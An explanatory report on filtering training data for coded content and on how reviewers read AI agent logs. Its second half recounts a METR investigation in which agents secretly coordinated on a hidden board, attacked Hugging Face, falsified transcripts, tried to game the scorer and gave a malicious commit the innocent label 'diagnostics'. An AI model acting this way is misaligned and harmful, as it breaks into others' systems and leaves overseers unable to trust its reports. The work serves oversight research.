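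There is too much training text to read all of it carefully. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million documents for the main stage of training and another 89 million for a shorter final stage, some 550 billion tokens in all. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to read one token, so reading all this text once with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, would take about 7.7 × 10²² operations. That is roughly two and a half times the number needed to train one of their own, much smaller models (about 3.1 × 10²²).

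### The C4 word list

Developers have therefore often relied on keyword screens. A well-known example is the screen used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a training set made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

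*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This difference is to be expected when a single listed word is enough to reject a page, since longer pages are more likely to contain one.

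Much of the removed text was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list also removed pages in some varieties of English far more often than others. Among pages classified by software that estimates dialect from word use, the list removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures describe the language of the pages, since nobody knew who had written them.

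Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training sets. They also note that people can express hateful or lewd meanings through innuendo, without using a blocklisted word, but they didn't measure how much innuendo of this kind remained in C4.

### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues kept the word list but added a classifier to check the texts it flagged. They wanted to know whether removing certain biology texts would keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons, even if someone later trained it further to bring them out. For safety, they used an existing collection of scientific papers on less dangerous subjects that stand in for the real ones. Below, "target documents" means these papers and other texts about the same subjects.

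The list was built from 15,231 target papers. Llama 3.3 read each paper and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text, then reviewed each term to confirm that it was relevant by itself. A term was kept only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences across those papers and a comparison set of general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.

The screen flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms, whereas one was enough in C4. It flagged 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.36% of those for the final stage. The rest went into the training data without further checks.

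The flagged documents can then go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT. It splits long documents into pieces, estimates the probability that each piece is target material, and removes the document if any piece exceeds a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.0105, so a probability just above 1% was enough to remove a document. At this cut-off, the two steps together removed 4.96% of the documents for the final stage, a little over half of what the list had flagged. At a cut-off of 0.5, they removed 2.02% of the final-stage documents and 0.94% of the main-stage documents.

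Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filter also worked, at least for this subject. On test questions that the researchers had screened to remove easy guesses, a model trained on unfiltered data answered 43% correctly, and models trained with different versions of the filter answered 34% to 37%. Random guessing would give 25%. In a harder format without visible answer options, accuracy was 36% without filtering and 24% to 27% with it, about as good as guessing. Average scores for general knowledge hardly changed.

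### What the 98% recall covers

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the list directly, with two sets of documents that neither the list nor the classifier had been built on.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

This is far better than the 20% recall that Blair and Maron found in their legal archive, partly because viruses and laboratory techniques have standard names. A scientist who avoided these names would confuse colleagues and make the paper harder to find, so a list of 6,178 of them covers most ways of writing about the subject.

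The test was also favourable to the list, because the target papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The two sets had no papers in common, but they dealt with the same subjects and had the same kind of authors, so they shared much of their vocabulary.

The rewritten versions were a harder test. Because most training data isn't scientific papers, the researchers had a smaller Llama model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, a news-style article and an exam. These rewrites made up about three-quarters of the target documents in the first test set. The list missed about 194 of the set's 9,782 target documents, so even if every miss was a rewrite, it caught more than 97% of the rewrites. Changing the genre evidently didn't remove the technical terms. But nobody had asked the model to avoid those terms, so the result is little evidence of how well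 the list would catch a writer who avoids them.

The researchers took the web pages in the second test set from pages that the list had already flagged, so there were no misses to find and recall on these pages was bound to be 100%. Adding the 1,027 flagged target pages to the first set raises recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, which is exactly the reported value. Precision dropped for the same reason, because the list had also flagged all 6,637 harmless web pages in the set and each one counted as a false alarm.

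These pages give an idea of the list's precision on real web text. Llama judged about 11% of the roughly 75,000 flagged pages to be target material. If those pages are typical, about nine in ten of the list's flags on the web are false alarms, a far higher share than in either test set. That explains why the researchers wanted a classifier to check the pages the list flags. The list's recall on web pages is unknown.

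### Why the classifier can't raise recall

The classifier reads only what the list has flagged. It can correct the list's false alarms, but it never receives the documents that the list missed. The recall of the whole filter is therefore

recall of both steps = recall of the list × share of flagged target documents that the classifier removes

The list and classifier together can't have higher recall than the list alone, because the classifier only removes documents the list has already caught. If the list catches 98% of the target documents and the classifier removes 95% of those, the filter catches 93%. A perfect classifier would only raise that to 98%.

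The limit could be much lower for coded documents. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents about a forbidden subject, of which 900 use the usual terms and 100 use euphemisms. The list flags 98% of the documents with the usual terms and 10% of those with euphemisms. The classifier, which also uses context, would recognise 95% and 60% respectively if it were run on all 1,000 documents. These rates are invented, and the table is calculated on the assumption that the list and the classifier make their mistakes independently.

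| Arrangement | Usual terms (900) | Euphemisms (100) | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 882 | 10 | 89.2% |
| List, then classifier | 838 | 6 | 84.4% |
| Classifier reads everything | 855 | 60 | 91.5% |
| Remove if either one flags | 899 | 64 | 96.3% |

The staged filter finds only 6 of the 100 euphemistic documents, although its classifier could have recognised 60 of them. A developer who tested the filter only on documents with the usual terms would measure 93% recall and see no sign of the problem.

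The last arrangement resembles the one in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which scores the training data with both a small classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples and Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It uses the higher of the two scores to miss as few unsafe documents as possible, but this also combines the false alarms of both. The project recovers some of the flagged material by rewriting harmful documents with an explanation of the harm, so that the model can still learn the facts in them.

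Developers can also screen documents without a word list. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers used a classifier to score web documents in nine languages for toxicity, then removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. This method can remove a document that contains no listed word. But the classifier was trained on examples labeled for toxicity, and the tests on AI replies showed that such classifiers can miss most toxicity that is only implied. The 5% cutoff is also arbitrary, since the share of toxic documents may not be 5% in every language.

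The list saves a fairly small amount of computing compared with what training uses. In O'Brien and colleagues' project, running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the computing used for training. If flagged documents are about as long as others, running it on everything would have taken about 3%. That is still substantial, but it would be a smaller share for a larger model trained on the same text. The classifier would probably need more training first, because the only general web pages it had learned from were ones the list had flagged.

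### Subjects without fixed terms

Screening with a list is harder when people write about the subject in every style. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They removed text about AI from the same kind of training data that O'Brien and colleagues had used, and trained a model of the same size on the rest.

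Their blocklist covers general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of nonhuman intelligent beings, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the documents for the main stage of training and 7.88% of those for the next stage, similar to the shares flagged by the biology list. The researchers removed every flagged document, without using a classifier to recover those flagged by mistake, and replaced the lost text by repeating documents that had passed.

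The list can match HAL by name. It would be less likely to catch a story in which "the caretaker" of a house gradually stops opening the doors for the family, and readers have to infer that the caretaker is a machine. Fiction often leaves its subject unnamed in this way, but technical papers rarely do.

The filter still had a clear effect. The researchers asked the models what an AI would do in thousands of invented situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful option on 45% of the main questions, and the one trained on filtered data chose it on 31%. On a separate set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. These results don't show how much text about AI the list missed, because nobody knows how a model trained on no text about AI would answer.

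Adding text worked better than removing it. When the researchers left the data unfiltered and added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, the share of harmful choices fell to 9% on the main questions and 6% on the separate ones. Filtering the data as well made little further difference. Developers may therefore do better to add good examples than to look for every bad one when no list can cover the meanings involved, though the study tested this only for the behaviour of AI systems.

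O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge found in a few documents than against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can acquire without learning any particular fact. The drop from 45% to 31% shows that filtering can reduce some tendencies too. A dog whistle involves both knowledge and a tendency, since its second meaning is a fact about how a group uses a word, while the hostility behind it also appears in much other text. Removing the pages that explain the term might keep a model from understanding it without making the model any less hostile. Filters that judge documents by their meaning are also limited because a model can sometimes pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it.

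### The test that is missing

None of these projects tested its filter on euphemistic documents, and there may be no published test that does. The closest is an audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They applied four training-data filters, including the C4 word list, to sentences from Common Crawl. They then gave 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged to three guardrail models (language models trained to recognise harmful text).

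The guardrails flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Many of the flags were for subjects that the filters don't cover, such as privacy and copyright. But one guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning to a group, and three of the four filters are supposed to catch such content.

That number is not a count of missed euphemisms, because Stranisci and colleagues didn't record whether the harm was stated or implied. The guardrails also make many mistakes. In a sample of 500 sentences, human annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. All the sentences also came from pages on which a filter had flagged something else, so they aren't typical of the web.

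*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports that explicit pornography made up 78% of the toxic content in unfiltered Common Crawl. In C4 and the more recent FineWeb, which are both filtered, subtler material such as racy descriptions of people made up 52% of the toxic content. Removing explicit pages could account for this shift without any increase in subtle material. If the other 22% in Common Crawl was all subtle, a filter that removed three-quarters of the explicit pages and none of the subtle ones would produce about the same shift. The figures are consistent with a filter that mostly catches explicit material, but they don't show how much subtle material it removed.

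Quality filters, which developers use to remove badly written or uninformative pages, don't make up for these misses. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that one such filter removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had classified as harmful.

A direct test would start with real documents whose coded meaning is known from another source, such as a court record or an explanation by a member of the group. Researchers must not use the filter's own list to find them, or they would repeat the problem with the flagged web pages. A writer would then produce a version of each document with the same meaning in direct words. If the filter caught 95% of the plain versions and 15% of the originals, the difference would be due to the wording, since the subject is the same. Harmless documents that use the same expressions literally would show how many false alarms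 the filter raises. The researchers should report results for the list and the classifier separately, so that readers can tell which one missed the coded documents. They could publish these rates without the documents, to avoid showing writers what gets through.

They should also read a random sample of what the filter leaves in, because a prepared test can contain only codes that somebody already knows. For the biology list, even 1,000 documents would be informative. By Llama's labels, the list caught roughly 4 million target documents in the main training set and left about 375 million documents unflagged. A random 1,000 of those unflagged documents would contain about ten target documents if the list had missed as many as it caught, and probably none if its recall on the web were really 98%. The readers would also miss some coded documents, because they would have only the text of a web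 page to go on.

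## How do reviewers work out what an AI agent's logs mean?

An AI agent's log usually gives a reviewer more evidence than the text of a single web page, because it can record the agent's actions and their results as well as what the agent wrote.

Reviewers first have to find the right entry and understand the ones around it. One transcript can run to millions of tokens and be full of abbreviations, invented names and ordinary words used in private senses. An entry may also describe a serious act in mild terms. METR is an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how reviewers dealt with these problems.

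The investigation concerned agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer (the software that marked their work) operated.

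Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the message board and from transcripts that each contained one agent's reasoning and actions.

### Why the messages are hard to read

This is the message that opened the main board:

zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

PHASEONE comes from the name of the program the agent had to break into. ARV010841 is the specified flaw. "No consumer" means that no other part of the program uses the flaw's output, so the agent could not use it to get the flag. "Seek idea" is a request for help from other agents. The letters "zz" have no meaning. The tool that listed the entries sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, and the investigators believe agents added "zz" to make their messages appear first.

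Each part of the message has a simple explanation, although the whole looks like a cipher. Agents posted by creating directories, so each message was a directory name, which had a limited length. To decode it, a reader needs to know the task, the sorting rule and something about the program, none of which is in the message.

Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared context without having to state it, because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) also reports that similar models coordinated without an explicitly shared protocol. A reviewer may therefore find no place in a log where the agents agreed on a term.

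### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so someone had to decide which transcripts were relevant. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. An AI agent searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that had written those fifteen and found only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them to the transcripts and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, which meant the transcripts left out most of the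 activity the investigators were trying to explain.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simpler search for the name of the board's location in Artifactory, followed by "zz". This found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and told an analysis agent to keep trying different methods if its first search failed.

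| Selection | Transcripts | Result of tracing sampled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the intrusion | About 285 | Writer found for 25% of about 300 messages about the attack (true share estimated at roughly 30%) |
| Both selections together | About 1,300 | Exact action found for 93 of 100 messages of all kinds, and only the writer for 6 more |

The rows cover different kinds of message, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR concludes that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stopped too early, and others had gaps because the agent's software environment had reset.

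This test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so a message on the board with no matching transcript reveals a gap in the transcripts. If the investigators had only read more of the transcripts they already had, they could not have told what was missing, just as Blair and Maron's lawyers could judge only the documents they had found.

The test can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, since none of their messages were available to sample. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, and agents also exchanged some files outside it.

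The investigators also checked what their "zz" rule had excluded. The board's location held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them began with "zz". Working with an OpenAI researcher, the investigators examined some of the other 18.8 million and concluded that these weren't deliberate communication. But in a random sample, more than 90% of the entries related to agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A reviewer looking for cheating rather than messages would have needed the excluded entries.

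### Why a channel is easier to find than a meaning

An agent can describe an attack as "diagnostics", "research" or "helping the team", or not describe it at all. But to use the board, it had to give the software the board's location. The complete transcript of any agent that used the board therefore contains that location, and a reviewer can search for it without understanding the messages.

OpenAI's earlier list of signs had also included the board's location, so the choice of search terms can't explain the whole improvement. How OpenAI combined the signs must have mattered too. A search that requires several signs together misses documents for the same reason Blair and Maron's searches did.

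Searching by meaning had a different weakness. The investigators asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts for agents communicating outside the main board. It found several other places where they did so but missed one method of sending messages, which was discovered only when the model searched for deleted or altered messages.

Searching for a channel's name shows which agents used it but not what they did there. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, so treating every user as an attacker would have been wrong about four times in ten. The search can select transcripts, but a reviewer still has to read them before accusing any agent.

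An agent's actions can also alert reviewers before anyone reads its logs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet. AISI had no system built specifically to monitor the test, but its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. AISI then identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

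Private vocabulary can sometimes help a search, because an invented name brings up fewer unrelated results than a word like "snow". collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes some 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on public sites, mostly a little-used German wiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave these posts to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he and other volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are only a few posts, and much of the activity remains unconfirmed.

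### Putting the entries in order

The order of events can change what an entry means. If an agent reads that a server is off limits and then connects to it, a later note about "checking connectivity" looks much worse than if the agent had read the warning only after connecting.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for example by running a command that printed the date. They estimated the times in between by counting entries:

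estimated time = earlier time + time between the two known points × (entries since the earlier point ÷ entries between the two points)

Suppose a transcript shows 12:00 at entry 100 and 12:30 at entry 160. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so a reviewer would estimate its time as 12:10. This method treats every entry as taking equally long, so the estimate can be far off if one command runs for hours.

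The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the times on either side. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These trials were easier than many real cases, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes of them.

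With these times, the investigators could trace messages from writers to readers and follow an idea as it spread. A reviewer would still have to find the original clock times to tell which of two events a minute apart came first.

### A glossary with evidence

Reviewers of such a log need a glossary because the agents gave ordinary words their own meanings. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They called the scorer "causal" because they thought it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find that moment in the transcript and disqualify the agent.

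The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't used the check they feared, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. A glossary should record what they meant by a word separately from whether their belief was true.

A reader who knows neither term could take "poisoned" to mean that somebody had attacked the agent or that its data contained something harmful. The agents' reasoning helps rule out these readings. One agent wrote "We just poisoned ourselves" after a search that had put the flag into its own log, so the word appears next to the act it describes.

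Even a well-supported definition may not cover every use. In another message, an agent told a team to "PREPARE_POISON", which METR explains as a call to load modified programs into temporary storage. "Poison" here is probably short for "cache poisoning", a standard security term for putting false material into such storage, rather than a reference to having seen a flag.

The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a phase of one of the agents' large projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually a later one that had taken over the work of the agent that started the board. This changes the meaning of many messages, because an instruction from "PHASEONE" came from a particular coordinator and wasn't part of a timetable. The larger set of transcripts also let the investigators trace nearly any message to its writer, which made them more confident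 that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

A useful glossary would therefore show the evidence for each entry and leave some entries unresolved. The definitions below follow the investigators' account, but the last column only illustrates how a reviewer might grade them.

| Term | Meaning in the log | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Checks how an agent obtained the flag | Messages and reasoning from several agents | High |
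| Poisoned | Has seen the flag in a way the scorer might reject | Agents' reasoning about having seen it | High, but the word has another use |
| PHASEONE | An agent's name | Messages traced to their writers | High, after an early misreading |
| Oracle | Probably the information gained from an experiment | The context of the messages | Medium |
| Service patch | A repair to software, or perhaps any response by people | One line of reasoning | Low |
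| Binding the forge | Unknown | One message | None |

Reviewers also shouldn't apply an entry from one log to another without fresh evidence, because the same letters can serve different purposes. On the Artifactory board, "zz" put a message at the top of a list, where readers could find it more easily. On the German wiki, an agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ", which delayed the page's deletion.

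### Language models as readers

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages.

The investigators' main tool was a classifier sweep, in which a model searched the collection for one kind of behaviour. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a summary. The investigators ran twelve such sweeps over the full collection.

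The sweeps flagged some cases that weren't real and missed others that were. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack or the cheating returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. A person could check all ten. When a sweep finds almost no cases, there are few results to check, and any cases it missed could be anywhere in the remaining text.

The investigators also tried two methods of grouping messages by what the agents were working on, neither of which needed a list of suspicious words.

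One method sorted messages by form, using patterns such as "ASK" or "REPLY" at the start. It assigned about 93% of the entries to a category, but this overstates how well it sorted messages, because 87% of all entries were pieces of files. The patterns categorised only 46% of the roughly 152,000 other entries. Many of the entries they missed were probably also pieces of files, so the success rate on real messages was higher than 46%, but how much higher is unknown.

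The other method grouped messages by meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that an agent had read or written in each stretch of transcript and summarised them using the surrounding text. An analysis agent then devised 56 categories of work, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. This method can group messages that share no words, but it depends on the model's understanding of each message. The classifier was very unreliable at distinguishing work on altering transcripts from work on tricking the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. They are easy to confuse because agents wanted to alter transcripts in order to trick the scorer.

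This second method found about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators think most of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post. They built the final step at the last minute and did not check exactly what context the classifier received. The groups are useful for seeing how the agents' work shifted from day to day, but they are weak evidence about any single message.

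Some errors were unrelated to coded language. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

### When the reviewer adopts the agent's view

A subtler problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In the clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. In the commit message, a short note explaining the purpose of a change, the agent wrote "isolated diagnostics". In a longer description, it called the change temporary network diagnostics.

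These words are euphemistic and false. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly state that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the matter, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. But those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

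METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent deliberately understated the deception. A reader who has just read a long stretch of an agent's reasoning has seen the agent's justifications many times but hardly anything about Hugging Face's interests. This can influence people too, although the investigators think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

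A second opinion didn't help here, partly because the second reader knew the first reader's conclusion. A blind review would be a better check. One reader would see only the change to the code, the account that submitted it and the rules of the task, without the agent's reasoning or its description of the change. Another would read the full transcript. Neither would see the other's answer until both had written down what the agent did and whether anyone with authority had allowed it. If the blind reader described an unauthorised intrusion and the other described routine diagnostics, a person would examine the original log entries. The investigators did not test this arrangement.

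At least one of the readers should also be a person or a model from another family. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used for their analysis. The investigators say they could not rule out that it would mislead them, though they did not notice it lying. Two copies of one model could also miss the same things, even if neither is deceptive.

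### Comparing words with actions and effects

The example of the deleted test shows what such a comparison involves. All the entries in this table are invented.

| Record | Entry | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Repair the program without removing any tests | Deleting a test is forbidden |
| Reasoning | "This test keeps failing. Remove it." | The agent intended to delete the test |
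| Command | Delete the test file | The agent tried to do so |
| Effect | The file is missing afterwards | The deletion succeeded |
| Report | "Streamlined the test suite" | The agent described the deletion mildly |

The command and its effect show what happened, and the instruction makes the deletion a violation. The agent's reasoning shows that the deletion was deliberate, but not why the agent chose the word "streamlined".

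Checking effects also guards against the opposite error, where a reviewer takes agents' messages literally and credits them with more than they achieved. One agent on the board said that the resets of the agents' software environments were periodic and predicted when the next would come, but the prediction was wrong. Agents also tried to create Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI says it has seen no sign that they succeeded.

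The records aren't always reliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a reviewer should check important actions against a copy of the records that the agent could not access.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was often much more direct than the descriptions they wrote for outsiders. One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Reviewers who can read an agent's reasoning can therefore look for differences between it and what the agent told other people.

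OpenAI appears to have drawn a similar lesson. It now examines its agents' reasoning much more closely and also monitors which tools they use and what they do with them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Outside researchers usually have less evidence than an agent's developer. The collusion.wiki researchers could read the agents' posts on the German wiki but not the reasoning behind them, which only OpenAI holds. The posts show that agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers say the reasoning would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy.

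### Has the wording drifted, or is it hiding something?

Agents can develop language that outsiders don't understand, even when they aren't trying to exclude anyone. The research laboratory Emergence ran eight simulated worlds, most of them for 16 days. Each world started with ten agents, which talked, built tools and voted on shared decisions. Individual agents introduced new expressions and others adopted them, although nobody had asked them to invent a language.

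One agent based on an Anthropic model wrote of "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním*, a Czech news article about the experiment from iDNES.cz, explains that "cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the sentence apparently means that three reviews had made the paper more accurate. The metaphor is fairly easy to understand once a reader knows this, and the activity it describes is legitimate.

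Emergence judged 40% of the messages unintelligible in the world with Google's Gemini models, 35% in the one with OpenAI's models and 30% in the one with Anthropic's Claude, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian article based on the laboratory's full report. It made these judgments by asking other language models to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. People might understand many more of the messages if they had a glossary and the rest of the log, or fewer if they didn't. Emergence also notes in the report that shared jargon is not, by itself, a sign of deliberate concealment.

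Niall Curry, a researcher quoted in the Czech article, suggests that agents may develop such language partly to communicate more efficiently and save computing power. That would fit the Artifactory messages, which agents had to abbreviate to stay within a length limit. It fits the sentence about cold hands less well, since "three reviewers checked the paper" would have been shorter.

A reviewer can look for evidence that distinguishes drift from concealment. Drift should affect routine and forbidden work alike. An agent that writes "streamlined" for every deletion may just have a habit, but concealment becomes more likely if it writes "deleted" for permitted deletions and "streamlined" only for forbidden ones. Wording that changes with the audience also suggests concealment, as when an agent describes an intrusion bluntly in its reasoning but calls it "diagnostics" to the people whose code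 it is changing. The strongest evidence would be reasoning in which the agent considers how a phrase will look to a reviewer and then chooses a milder one.

The investigators searched for attempts to evade detection. They found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding things from people. The agents used terms such as "poisoned" when trying to deceive the scorer, and made little effort to disguise what they meant. Yet the malicious change with the innocent description shows that some agents did mislead outsiders, and a sweep by GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed other cases.

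Sometimes reviewers can't tell from the text what an agent meant. One agent considered withholding a method from the board to avoid a "swarm and service patch". It may have meant only that somebody would repair the software, or it may have been referring indirectly to other ways people might respond. Another agent preferred an option because it would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent took this to mean less likely to trigger an automatic filter, but it could also mean less suspicious to a human observer.

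Outside researchers can't easily reexamine such cases because many of the original words are not public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning verbatim. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased others and marked the parts they weren't sure they had understood. A paraphrase can convey what the investigators thought an agent meant, but other readers need the original wording to check that interpretation.

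## How can one tell whether a detector works?

Most test sets label each item as either coded or harmless, which leaves little room for the kind of doubt that METR's investigators recorded. The score counts how often the detector matches these labels. The test can therefore be no better than its labels, and the people who write them may not know the code.

### Who can label a coded text?

The people who know a code best are its users, and they have little reason to help outsiders understand it. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) presents the glossary that Sasse and colleagues later used in tests on Gab and Twitter. Its compilers were outsiders to nearly all the groups whose terms it lists. They wanted insiders to check the entries, but an insider who confirmed a dog whistle would make it less useful to the group.

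Human labellers can miss slang they don't know, so a detector may be right when it disagrees with the label. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested four language models on tweets that might concern opioids. One tweet mentioned "actavis". The human labeller marked it as unrelated to opioids, and so did all six word lists in the comparison, but all four models flagged it. When the researchers looked again, they found that Actavis was a company that used to make a cough syrup with codeine, the main ingredient of a drink called "lean". Scoring the models against the original label would count their correct answers as false alarms.

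Asking insiders doesn't settle every case either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Members of these communities read 100 texts for each of three slurs and decided whether they would report each text as hate speech. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs.

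Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through AI research networks, and the researchers deliberately gave them no training. Shared instructions might have increased agreement. But part of the disagreement was probably about harm rather than meaning, since two readers can understand a joke the same way and still differ about whether to report it. Labels for coded meaning will be more consistent if annotators first record what a text means and then separately record whether it is harmful.

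Published datasets often hide such disagreement. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 48 of them settle disputes by majority vote and nine discard the disputed items. More than half don't report who the annotators were. A developer could raise a detector's score considerably by discarding disputed posts, without improving the detector. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), classifiers were over 22 percentage points less accurate on posts that annotators disagreed about than on posts they agreed about.

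Having an expert relabel a small sample can show which labels are unreliable. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 of 1,200 TikTok items that paid annotators had sorted into anti-immigrant and other. The expert, who couldn't see the earlier labels, agreed with 96.3% of them where the annotators had been unanimous, but only 71.8% where the annotators had disagreed.

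### What kappa measures

When two people label the same texts, they will agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, for an observed agreement of 70%. One person labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. If they had guessed at those rates, both would have chosen "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, for a chance agreement of 54%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

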